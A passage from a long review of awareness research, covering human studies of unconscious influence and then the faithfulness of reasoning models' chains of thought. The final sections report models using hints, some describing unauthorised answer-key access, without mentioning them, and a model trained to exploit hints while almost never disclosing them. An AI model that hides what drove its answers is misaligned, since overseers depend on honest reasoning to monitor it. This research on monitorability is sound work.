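McLaren, Dunn and colleagues doubt that this is conclusive. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, another commentary on Newell and Shanks's review, they argue that people who have to report on their decisions may adopt a conscious strategy when they would otherwise have used an unconscious one. The unchanged accuracy is a null result, and Newell and Shanks criticise their opponents for relying on null results. A new strategy could change how people weight the cues without changing their accuracy, so comparing the weights with and without the ratings would be a better check. Even that comparison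 could miss a change from unconscious to conscious use of the same weights.

*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) gives reason to take the objection seriously. In the study, 24 students solved four kinds of problem, either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students had to work out which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no reliable effect on accuracy for anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. Ericsson and Simon's model had suggested that thinking aloud would not affect accuracy on the gambles but might affect it on the visual puzzles, so researchers cannot rely on the model to predict when questions are harmless.

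Students who knew that they would have to report their thoughts just after each problem also performed differently on some tasks, perhaps because they were trying to remember what to report. Their reports were also poor. When they could see only their answer, they made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than students who had thought aloud. When they saw an addition problem again, they made more statements than students who had thought aloud, 13.3 on average compared with 10.1. Russo and colleagues suspect that they were partly solving the problem again and reporting the new steps as memories, but some of the extra steps may have been real ones that students were too busy to mention while adding aloud.

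### Interpreting late denials and admissions

How much a late answer reveals depends on how common the two errors are. Let *f* be the probability that someone who knew of the influence at the time will deny it later, and *g* the probability that someone who did not know will admit it later. A denial then multiplies the odds that the person had been unaware by (1 − *g*)/*f*. An admission multiplies the odds that the person had been aware by (1 − *f*)/*g*. Some invented figures show how these ratios behave:

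| Knew, but later denies it (*f*) | Did not know, but later admits it (*g*) | Strength of a denial | Strength of an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

People may deny an influence because they have forgotten it, or admit one that they only inferred later. If both are common, neither answer shows whether they knew of the influence at the time. A researcher who treats a denial as evidence of unawareness therefore has to show that people would still remember the influence if they had known of it. One way to check is to question separate groups after different delays. If denials become more common as the delay grows, people are forgetting, and some had probably already forgotten when the first group was questioned.

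To treat an admission as evidence of earlier awareness, a researcher needs to know how often people who had not known would give the same answer. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, a study of primary-school children, included a group for whom the cues in a prediction task predicted nothing. After each item, the children said whether they had guessed or used something such as intuition, memory or a rule. Answers from the group with uninformative cues show how often children claim knowledge that the task could not have given them.

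Comparison with such a group may still underestimate how often people infer an influence, if they infer it from their own reactions. People who have never received a shock after the tone will not tense up when they hear it, so they have no reaction to interpret. A better comparison group would have the reaction for some other reason, like the people in Bar-Anan and colleagues' experiments who already liked a character. Forgetting is a smaller concern than inference for a language model that can reread its prompt when questioned, so this kind of check is more important for its admissions than for its denials.

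## What follows when a test finds no awareness

Researchers usually conclude that people were unaware of something because their scores on an awareness test did not differ significantly from chance. That result can mean that people knew nothing, or that the study was too small to detect what they knew.

### How often a small study misses awareness

A small study can miss awareness that people have. Suppose people are somewhat aware of an influence and their scores on an awareness test average 0.3 standard deviations above chance. A researcher tests 20 of them, using the conventional 5% significance level. The average of 20 scores has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.22 standard deviations, so it has to be about 0.47 standard deviations above chance to be significant. Only about a quarter of such studies will get an average that high.

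A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The lower the power, the weaker the evidence of unawareness from a non-significant result. The strength of that evidence can be calculated with the same kind of ratio used for omissions. If people are unaware, 95% of studies will have a non-significant result. If they are aware to the degree just described, so will 75% of studies with 20 people. A non-significant result from a study of that size therefore multiplies the odds of unawareness by only 95/75, or about 1.3.

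| People tested | Power | Factor by which a non-significant result multiplies the odds of unawareness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 55% | 2.1 |
| 90 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 150 | 95% | about 20 |

The average score is more informative than the fact that it was not significant. If 20 people averaged exactly chance, their scores would be about 2.5 times as probable if they were unaware as if their true average were 0.3. For this ratio, called the Bayes factor, to reach 10, 52 people would have to average exactly chance.

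### Awareness tests in contextual cuing

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, looked for this problem in research on *contextual cuing*. In these experiments, people search for a T among Ls and press a key to show which way it is turned. Half of the displays recur throughout the experiment, and the rest are new each time. People get faster overall, but they improve more on the repeated displays, so they must have learned something about them. Afterwards, the experimenters mix repeated displays with new ones and ask people which they have seen before, or they replace the T with another L and ask people to guess where the T would have been.

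Vadillo's team collected 181 of these awareness tests from 73 studies. In 78.5% of them, people did not score significantly differently from chance, but the results support unconscious learning less well than that figure suggests. If nobody had been aware, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant, but 21.5% were. People also scored above chance in about two thirds of the experiments and below it in only about one in seven.

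The studies gave enough detail to calculate an effect size for 96 of the tests. The pooled average was 0.31 standard deviations above chance, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.37. With the median sample of 16 people, a test has about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Almost exactly that proportion of the tests were significant.

Publication bias could have produced some of these positive results, although researchers who want to show unconscious learning have little reason to favour them. If bias had produced them, significant results should be most common in the weakest studies, where chance produces the largest errors. Vadillo's team instead found them more common in studies whose awareness tests had more trials, and perhaps in those with more participants. In one earlier experiment, scores did not differ significantly from chance over 24 trials but did over 96.

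Even the tests that were not individually significant averaged 0.16 above chance. Vadillo and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people were aware in some experiments and unaware in others. This is weak evidence, because a mixture of the two would give the same result. Most small studies of people with some awareness give nonsignificant results, so they would raise the average of the nonsignificant tests above zero even if people in the other studies were unaware. The effects also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so people may have known nothing in some experiments. The true overall average may also be below 0.31, since many studies gave no figures for their nonsignificant results, which were probably smaller.

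Awareness this slight could still explain the effect on search times, even though that effect is usually more than one standard deviation. Search times come from hundreds of trials, while an awareness test rarely has more than 40. People also seem to learn only a few of the displays. If a person has learned two of 12 repeated displays and guesses about the other ten and about 12 new ones, they will call about 58% of the repeated displays familiar and 50% of the new ones. Vadillo's team simulated this case and got an effect size of 0.44, before adding any other source of error. The two measures also differ greatly when the backgrounds are photographs of natural scenes, where even believers in unconscious cuing accept that people know what they have learned. In one such experiment, the effect size was 1.14 for awareness and 6.54 for search times.

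The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor for each of the 96 tests. Most favoured unawareness, but never strongly, whereas some strongly favoured awareness. The many mild results are weaker support for unawareness than they look, because the team used a standard calculation which assumes that any awareness has an even chance of exceeding 0.7 standard deviations. A small study that finds an effect of 0.2 will then favour unawareness, because 0.2 is much smaller than the effect assumed for awareness.

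*Unconscious or underpowered?* raises the same problem for experiments in which people learn where a target is most likely to appear. There too, according to *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, people's awareness is reliably above chance when researchers pool the data, although almost all of the individual studies claim the opposite. These results show that people in such experiments typically know something by an objective standard, though they may not know that they know it, as Dienes and Berry's distinction implies.

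### Selecting the people who seem unaware

A group can average above chance even if some of its members know nothing. Researchers therefore often set aside everyone who did well on the awareness test and check whether the remaining people still show the effect. This seems to remove the problem, since everyone left has scored at or near chance. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, traces the practice to a 19th-century experiment by Peirce and Jastrow, in which people compared two very similar pressures on a finger and were right more often than chance even when they reported no confidence at all. He argues that selecting people in this way cannot establish that they were unaware, because of *regression to the mean*:

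1. Each person's score on the awareness test is their true awareness plus an error, which may come from lucky guesses or lapses of attention.
2. Across the whole group, these errors average out to about zero.
3. The researcher keeps only those who scored at or below chance. Some of them know little, but others know something and had bad luck, so the errors in the selected group average below zero.
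4. The selected people's true awareness is therefore higher than their scores suggest.
5. Their bad luck on the awareness test does not carry over to the performance measure, so whatever they do know can still show up there.

Shanks illustrates this with a simulation of 200 people. Each person has a single quantity of knowledge, *S*, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which contributes to both measures:

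performance = 100*S* + 30*e*₁

awareness score = 0.3*S* + *e*₂

The errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Chance is zero on both measures, and performance could represent the milliseconds a person saves on repeated displays. Average performance was 101 in the whole group and 64 among those with awareness scores of zero or below. The model contains no unconscious knowledge, even though the second group appears to have learned without awareness. The equations imply that people selected in this way will have awareness scores averaging 0.73 below chance, while their true awareness, 0.3*S*, averages 0.21 above it.

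A second awareness test can reveal these errors in real data, where nobody can see them directly. If the selected people are truly unaware, they should do no better on the second test. Shanks checked this in a contextual cuing experiment with 40 people, who had to say which quarter of the screen hid the target. Guessing would give 25% correct, and the group averaged 31% on the first half of the test. Fourteen people scored 25% or less, yet they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated displays than on new ones. On the second half, nine of the 14 improved, two did worse and three stayed the same, with an average gain of 8 percentage points.

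Practice cannot explain the gain, because people who scored badly on the second half had done better on the first, by about 10 points. The correlation between the two halves, which estimates the test's *reliability*, was only 0.37. If a group is selected for extreme scores, its average on a retest should be only about 0.37 times as far from the overall average as it was before. A rough calculation from the published figures therefore predicts a gain of 7 points, close to the 8 that Shanks found. The same calculation gives the 14 people an average of about 28% on the second half, so their true awareness was probably slight.

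### How much regression can explain

The size of the artefact depends on how unreliable the awareness test is. If researchers classified people by tossing a coin, the "unaware" group would perform as well as everyone else. Shanks's simulation is close to that extreme, because its awareness test has a reliability of about 0.08, compared with 0.37 in the real experiment. If the reliability rises to 0.37 and everything else in the model stays the same, the expected performance of the "unaware" group falls from about 72 to about 26.

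Regression to the mean is harder to use as an explanation when the awareness test is good. In 2012 Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. They showed expressions such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" to one eye while flashing patterns at the other, which usually keeps people from seeing the expression. People then read a number aloud, and were slightly faster when it was the right answer. For the awareness test, people saw the expressions again and said whether the first digit was odd or even. Of 42 people, 34 scored above chance, and the average score was 65%. The researchers excluded 25 people as aware, and the remaining 17 read the right answer 15 milliseconds faster than a wrong one.

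Shanks calculates how much of an effect to expect in such a group from regression alone. With both measures expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the formula is

expected performance = *r* × awareness score,

where *r* is the correlation between the two measures across all participants. Here *r* was about 0.2, which gives an expected effect of about 7 milliseconds. This was just inside the margin of error around the 15 that Sklar's team found, so Shanks concludes that regression could be enough. But the correlation would also be weak if the effect did not depend on awareness. As Shanks accepts, a result that fits the formula is therefore no evidence against unconscious processing.

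Another calculation is less favourable to the regression account. The awareness test in this line of work had a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9. The 17 people scored almost exactly at chance, so their true accuracy, corrected for regression, was probably between 51% and 55%. If the effect were proportional to awareness, they should have been only 1 to 4 milliseconds faster, but the margin of error around their actual result runs from 7 to 23 milliseconds. Regression therefore explains the result only if a trace of awareness produces nearly the full effect. It may do so, but 17 people are too few to tell.

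Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, argue from their own simulations that Shanks overestimated the artefact. A published reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, defends the criticism. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Selecting people who score low on an imperfect awareness test always makes the group look less aware than it is, and whether this explains a particular result depends on how large the bias is in that study.

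### Better evidence of unawareness

The simplest remedy is to use separate data for selecting people and for measuring their awareness. Shanks suggests splitting one test into odd and even trials. If people selected on the odd trials also score at chance on the even trials and still show the effect, regression to the mean cannot explain it. The selected group may be small, though, so the test may again lack the power to detect awareness.

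Researchers usually classify a person as unaware if their score is not significantly above chance. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose using a Bayes factor instead, so that a person counts as unaware only if their answers positively support a lack of knowledge. This should exclude many of the people who knew something but scored poorly by chance, though it leaves some people unclassified. The psychologist Zoltan Dienes has applied a similar idea to single trials. In *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*, he tests whether awareness falls within a small range around zero, because measurement error makes it unrealistic to expect exactly zero.

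Another approach is to estimate the relation between awareness and performance across all participants, then use it to predict performance at zero awareness. This avoids selecting participants, but an ordinary regression line gives the wrong answer when the awareness scores contain error, because the error flattens the line and raises its value at zero. In Shanks's simulation, the line predicts a performance of 92 at zero awareness, although the true figure is 0. A model that treats both scores as imperfect measures of what people know, and includes an estimate of each test's reliability, can correct for this.

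Such joint models can also compare two accounts, one in which the same knowledge produces both measures and one in which each has its own source. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* warns that one performance score and one awareness score per person are generally too little data to tell the accounts apart. It recommends richer data and more replication. It also says that a clear case, in which nearly everyone performs well but scores at chance on a strong awareness test, is extremely hard to find.

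Researchers can also design a study so that they don't have to select participants. In the 1890s the psychologist Boris Sidis placed people so far from a card that they saw only a blur, then had them guess the letter or number on it. They guessed much better than chance. He included every trial, so regression to the mean was not a problem, although the participants may have been reluctant to report weak impressions. In later studies of subliminal perception, researchers often adjusted how long a stimulus appeared until each person could no longer identify it. Shanks suspects that this practice declined because it takes so long.

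Recent work has mostly reinforced the case against selection. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) reports an experiment with words shown for different lengths of time, in which the choice of analysis affected whether the words' influence appeared unconscious. At a conference in 2025, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer argued that keeping only the trials on which people report seeing little does not show that they could not see the stimulus, because they may have been able to tell the stimuli apart quite well under the same conditions. The researchers recommended looking for changes in conditions that affect measures of influence and awareness differently. The most convincing case would be a change that strengthens the influence while making the stimulus harder to report, because a single source of knowledge that raised both measures could not push them in opposite directions.

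### The burden of proof

These problems help explain why Newell and Shanks found "little convincing evidence" of unconscious influences in the research on decisions that they reviewed. They also concluded that such influences should not have a prominent role in theories of decision making. This second conclusion needs more support, because even if a non-significant awareness test does not show that people were unaware, it does not follow that they were aware. A reader can accept every criticism of the evidence and still ask why theories should assume awareness by default.

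In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, a commentary on the review, Uhlmann agrees that weak tests have failed to detect awareness. Early studies, for example, found almost no correlation between the attitudes people reported and their scores on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from response times. Researchers took this as a sign that people were unaware of the inferred attitudes, but the correlation became robust once they corrected for measurement error. But Uhlmann points out that the clearest evidence that a test works is that it finds awareness. When it finds none, a sceptic can always object that it was not sensitive or relevant enough, and sometimes thinks of the objection only after seeing the result.

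He therefore asks that researchers who claim an influence was conscious bear the same burden of proof as those who claim it was unconscious. A lenient standard would require a significant relation between people's awareness and the effect, and a strict one would require the effect to appear only in people who report awareness. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their response to the commentaries, Shanks and Newell say that studies of conditioning meet such a standard, because in numerous experiments people responded to a signal only when they could report what it predicted. This is a good answer for conditioning, but it doesn't provide the same evidence for other kinds of decision. By the argument about power, the claim that people without awareness showed no response also needs large samples.

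Hassin and Milyavsky (2014), in *But what if the default is defaulting?*, question why anyone should presume that decisions are conscious, and call for rigorous data on what consciousness contributes to them. Commentaries by Jonathan Evans and by Dijksterhuis and colleagues raise similar objections, suggesting that Newell and Shanks treat consciousness as a kind of substance with mysterious powers over the brain. Shanks and Newell answer that all mental states are brain states, and that saying a conscious belief caused an action is no more mysterious than saying a line of code made a printer start. They give the example of a light switch, which people press because they believe it works and stop pressing if told it is disconnected. Shanks and Newell contend that nobody has a comparably clear and agreed case of an unreportable state causing behaviour.

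The light switch example shows that beliefs people can report affect what they do. It does not show that a belief has this effect because it is conscious, since the same belief could guide the action and also be available for report. Shanks and Newell admit that it is hard to show that reported knowledge caused a decision, even when people report it at the time. Their default also depends partly on how they define a decision. They exclude low-level visual processing, as well as habits, on the grounds that a pianist does not decide to play each note. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes many of the examples that someone with the opposite default would start from.

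The psychologists Sher and Winkielman expect gaps between what people know and what they can report, because making a decision and reporting on it are different tasks. If the mind consists of many specialised processes that share only some of their results, information can affect a choice without reaching the process that produces the report. They challenged Newell and Shanks to describe a mind in which such gaps could never occur.

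Shanks and Newell accept that a gap between knowing and reporting is possible, but they reject the picture of a report as a second process that inspects the first. In their view, many mental states are reportable by nature, and knowing and reporting are much more tightly linked than most researchers assume. They regard this as an empirical claim, and an argument about mental architecture cannot refute it. Sher and Winkielman do raise the probability, before anyone looks at a particular study, that some unconscious influences exist. They also observe that researchers in this field have incentives both to find an effect on behaviour and to miss any awareness of it, and Shanks and Newell wholeheartedly agree. Vadillo's team found circumstantial support for this in research on contextual cuing, where papers whose titles mentioned implicitness or awareness tended to appear in journals with higher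 impact factors.

These arguments about the default show that weak evidence of unawareness should leave a reader uncertain, unless there is separate evidence that people were aware. The arguments do not make any particular experiment more convincing.

### Findings that critics put forward

Other replies defend specific results. Dijksterhuis and colleagues accuse Newell and Shanks of cherry-picking studies of *deliberation without attention*, the claim that people make better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking the choice over. They cite a meta-analysis that identified the conditions under which the effect is strongest. Shanks and Newell concede that their review was selective, which they say was unavoidable in such a large literature, but say that they chose the strongest evidence on either side. They also describe an experiment by Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, who found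 no advantage for distraction under the conditions identified in the meta-analysis. One null result cannot overturn a meta-analysis, but the experiment was a fair test of whether those conditions produce the effect.

Dijksterhuis's team also asked why the review had ignored a 2008 brain-imaging study by Soon and colleagues. Participants watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and reported which letter was showing when they made their decision. Several seconds before the reported decision, activity in two brain regions already contained information about which button they would press. Shanks and Newell suggest that people may consciously lean towards one button and report a decision only when the lean becomes strong, say 70 to 30. This explanation, which again relies on a reporting threshold, is plausible, but Soon's team never asked participants about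 a weaker lean. Shanks and Newell also write of a conscious build-up lasting tens or hundreds of milliseconds, which is much shorter than several seconds.

Uhlmann offers two kinds of evidence that do not depend on finding no awareness. When people have to give reasons for an attitude, they often report a different attitude and become less satisfied with choices they make afterwards. He infers that they did not know their real reasons. Shanks and Newell reply that people may know the immediate basis of their choice whether or not they are asked for reasons, and that being asked may change that basis. Uhlmann objects that nobody has shown that people take in new considerations when they give reasons, and that genuine new considerations should not leave them less satisfied. His objection has some force, but people can be aware of reasons that turn out to be bad.

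His other evidence is that priming weakens or reverses when people notice the prime or suspect its influence. Shanks and Newell reply that a change from weak to strong awareness could explain this, so the people who showed priming may have been weakly aware. They are right about awareness of the prime itself. But if people correct for an influence once they recognise it, those who showed the full effect probably had not recognised how the prime was affecting them. This argument holds only if the priming is real, and the failed replications cast doubt on some of the best-known effects.

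A letter-naming task avoids null results more directly. Persaud and McLeod flashed either "b" or "h" and asked people to name the letter that had *not* appeared. People mostly succeeded when the letter was on screen for 15 milliseconds, but when it appeared for only 5 to 10 milliseconds, they tended to name the letter they had been shown. If they had seen nothing, they would have been right half the time. Doing worse than that suggests that the letter influenced their answers even though they couldn't use it as instructed.

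Shanks and Newell call the demonstration elegant and include it in a short list of research worth pursuing, though they note that other researchers using the task have not replicated the result. They also point out that people could name the letter correctly when asked to at the same durations, which researchers would normally count as conscious perception. That objection holds only if correct naming requires awareness, which is the point in dispute, so the failed replications are a better reason for caution.

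Shanks and Newell make a further concession to McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, whose commentary cites experiments on how people sort stimuli into categories. In these experiments, people who can state the rule they are using respond to new stimuli in a strikingly different pattern from people who cannot. Shanks and Newell call this "impressive evidence for unconscious influences", but caution that the researchers asked about the rule only afterwards. Because the argument for unawareness here rests on a difference in behaviour as well as a failure to report the rule, it depends less on the accuracy of any one awareness test.

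## What a model's silence about a hint shows

In a 2025 Anthropic paper, Chen and colleagues reported how often two reasoning models mentioned a hint after using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Much of the later dispute about whether people can trust a chain of thought starts from these figures. Newer experiments have found very different rates, and researchers disagree about what the remaining omissions mean.

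### How often models mention hints

Some of Anthropic's hints suggested wrongdoing, and the models often left those out too. In prompts that described unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The lowest rates of mentioning hints came from an experiment that trained a model by rewarding it for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

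In Young's experiment with 12 open-weight models, the rates of mentioning the hint were much higher, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1, the only model in both studies, mentioned the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably accounts for some of the difference. R1 may also have changed between the studies, which used different ways of judging whether a model had mentioned the hint.

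How often models mention a hint also depends on where researchers look. When Young searched for keywords such as "professor", about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained one, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who read only that model's final answers might conclude that it had no information about the hints, although its reasoning had referred to nearly all of them. Young describes the models as suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a final answer is a short argument for one option, and the hint adds little support.

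Anthropic's reports on newer Claude models stated that these models used such hints much less than earlier ones did, in some settings "essentially not at all". A 2026 replication, run with Redwood Research's automated research system, tested this on thirty models, including ten versions of Claude. All thirty still followed hints. When the hint was incorrect, they all followed it less often and mentioned it more often, with a median gap in mentions of 34 percentage points. The developers of many of the newer models release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out some mentions of the hint.

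The gap between correct and incorrect hints could be a product of the method. A correct hint counts as an influence if the model first answers wrongly and then, with the hint, answers correctly. But a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt without any help, and then it has no influence from the hint to mention. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a report from an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 52 of 198 difficult science questions wrongly on a first run without hints. On a second run, also without hints, it got 16 of those 52 right.

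The replication therefore reran each of these questions without the hint, for five runs in all, and dropped any that the model got right even once. This removed about 41% of the correct-hint cases. The median gap fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap. Five runs can't catch every question that a model can sometimes solve without the hint, because one that it solves one time in seven will survive the check about half the time. Still, the remaining cases are much less likely than the original ones to involve questions that the model could have solved without the hint.

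Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A likely reason is that an incorrect hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address it in its reasoning, while a correct hint agrees with an argument the model can make anyway. If so, whether the model mentions a hint depends partly on whether it has anything to say about it, and an omission is weaker evidence that the model had no information about the hint.

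### What counts as a mention

The replication also failed to reproduce Anthropic's results for R1, possibly in part because of the model used as a judge. Researchers usually have another language model read the reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. Claude 3 Opus, which predates the original study, found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. Its figure was close to the published one.

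Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three methods on the 10,276 cases from his earlier experiment. A search for key phrases found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. It was only 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The models' ranking also depended on the method. For example, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the search and panel, but seventh under Sonnet.

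| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the search and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened in only two. In most of those 883, the reasoning presumably mentioned the professor but gave other grounds for the answer. A study that uses the stricter standard will count these cases as unfaithful, even though the model had information about the hint and mentioned it. The reasoning left out the hint's effect on the answer, so these cases bear only on whether the model was aware of that effect.

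### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that chains of thought are a way of interpreting a model. It reports that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. In response, Zaman and Srivastava accept that chains of thought can be unfaithful but argue that one that omits the hint may only be incomplete.

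To test this, they took reasoning that did not mention the hint, replaced all of it with an ellipsis, and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% in one. But the results varied greatly. When Llama-3.3-70B had followed a metadata hint on one set of questions, replacing the reasoning changed only one of 471 answers. The model didn't need its written reasoning to reach the hinted answer in nearly all of those cases, so it seems too generous to call that reasoning merely incomplete.

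Their other test gives a model more chances to mention the hint. They drew 128 samples for each question and kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If *n* samples switched and *c* of those acknowledged the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one acknowledgement is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all questions. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose ten samples switched and two of them acknowledged the hint. There are 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten, and 56 of them contain no acknowledgement, so faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. For one sample it would be 20%, and for nine it would be 100%.

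The small model gemma-3-4b-it scored almost 90% at 16 samples when the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured some answer. Two other small models improved but stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference for most models when the hint was in metadata or when black squares marked the hinted option. The main exceptions were Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not metadata or visual marks, as worth acknowledging.

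They conclude from the extra samples that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But each of the 16 explanations is as compressed as before, so the test does not show that a longer explanation would have included the hint. Anthropic found that reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which counts against that idea, though a long text can also leave things out.

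Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@*k* picks out a few lucky runs. They reply that the score would not rise steadily with *k* if mentions were random. This is mistaken, because the formula never lets the score fall as *k* grows, and the score rises whenever some samples mention the hint and others do not. They also argue that random mentions should produce similar growth for every type of hint. But random mentions can produce very different curves if single runs mention some types of hint more often than others. In single runs, gemma-3-4b-it acknowledged the professor in about 18% of cases and the metadata in about 0.5%. If each run independently had those chances, 16 runs would include at least one acknowledgement 96% of the time for the professor and 8% of the time for the metadata, which is roughly the pattern they found.

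The judge also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels on 100 cases, it missed about two thirds of the real acknowledgements and reported an acknowledgement in 11% of the cases that had none. The researchers worry mainly about the misses, which is reasonable for their ellipsis test, but false alarms matter more for faithful@*k* because they accumulate across runs. If each run had an independent 11% chance of a false alarm, a set of 16 runs that never acknowledged the hint would contain at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The rate must have been lower for metadata, because the judge hardly ever reported an acknowledgement there, but false alarms may have inflated the curve for the professor.

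### One mention among many silent runs

Even if some mentions of the hint are real, they don't by themselves show that the model had the same information in the runs that left it out, though there is a good argument for part of that conclusion. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its reasoning, and it does so identically every time, apart from small numerical differences. Runs diverge because the model then picks each word partly at random. So if the reasoning in one run refers to the professor, whatever made that reference possible was already present when the model began its reasoning in every other run.

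How much these mentions show depends on how often they occur. If one run in five mentions the professor, the information was easy to report from the start, and the other runs probably just continued differently. If only one run in 200 does, the mention may depend on an unusual opening, such as a restatement of the entire prompt, and the information may never have become available to report in the other runs. Mentions would also be rare if the model reported only signals above some threshold and a weak signal from the hint crossed it occasionally.

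A model's awareness of a hint's effect in one run does not show that it was aware of the effect in another. In one run, the model may reason that the professor is probably right and adopt the answer for that reason. In a run that never mentions the hint, the hint may only have made certain arguments for the answer more likely to appear. The explanation that is correct for the first run would then be wrong for the second, even though both end with the same answer. A better way to learn about the silent run is to ask the model about it directly or to examine its activations.

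### Influence through the written reasoning

If a silent run can reach the hinted answer through its arguments, then changing the arguments should change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with *causal mediation analysis*, which divides an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that does not. The intermediate step here is the written reasoning. For each question they measured the probability of the hinted answer under three conditions:

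- the plain question, followed by the reasoning that the model had written for it;
- the question with the hint, followed by that same reasoning;
- the plain question, followed by the reasoning that the model had written with the hint present.

The second probability minus the first is the direct effect, because only the hint has changed. The third probability minus the first is the indirect effect, because only the reasoning has changed. If the three probabilities were 10%, 25% and 40%, the direct effect would be 15 percentage points and the indirect effect would be 30.

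For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which fits the ellipsis test, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, by contrast, the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely with metadata, so the hint must have worked in spite of the reasoning.

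These results show that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, but they don't show that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. Suppose a model settles on B because of the hint and then writes a justification that ends by endorsing B. Pasting that text under the question without the hint will make B more likely, so the analysis will record an indirect effect even though the model wrote the justification after choosing B.

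In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined where in the reasoning the influence enters. They found 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the professor. They placed its first sentence under the question, with the professor's opinion removed, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the chain.

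The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers transplanted more of the reasoning produced with the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, and the model did not immediately reject the biased text even though the hint was gone. These models often begin to correct themselves with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

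Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. A model writing a chain of thought makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step, and the hint slightly biases these choices. They regard the result as "genuine, albeit biased" reasoning, but accept that it is partly after the fact, since the hint makes the model more likely to produce arguments for the hinted answer. They also point out that hints usually don't change the answer, which would be odd if models simply adopted the hint and then justified it.

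The gradual increase is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers chose reasoning that ended at the hinted answer, and most reasoning that ends at some answer will probably favour it more and more as it proceeds, with or without a hint. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the pattern is due to the hint. The drop in self-correction is better evidence of a tilt, because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without the hint. It also shows why such a tilt is hard to find in the text, since a reader can't see a correction that the model would have made without the hint.

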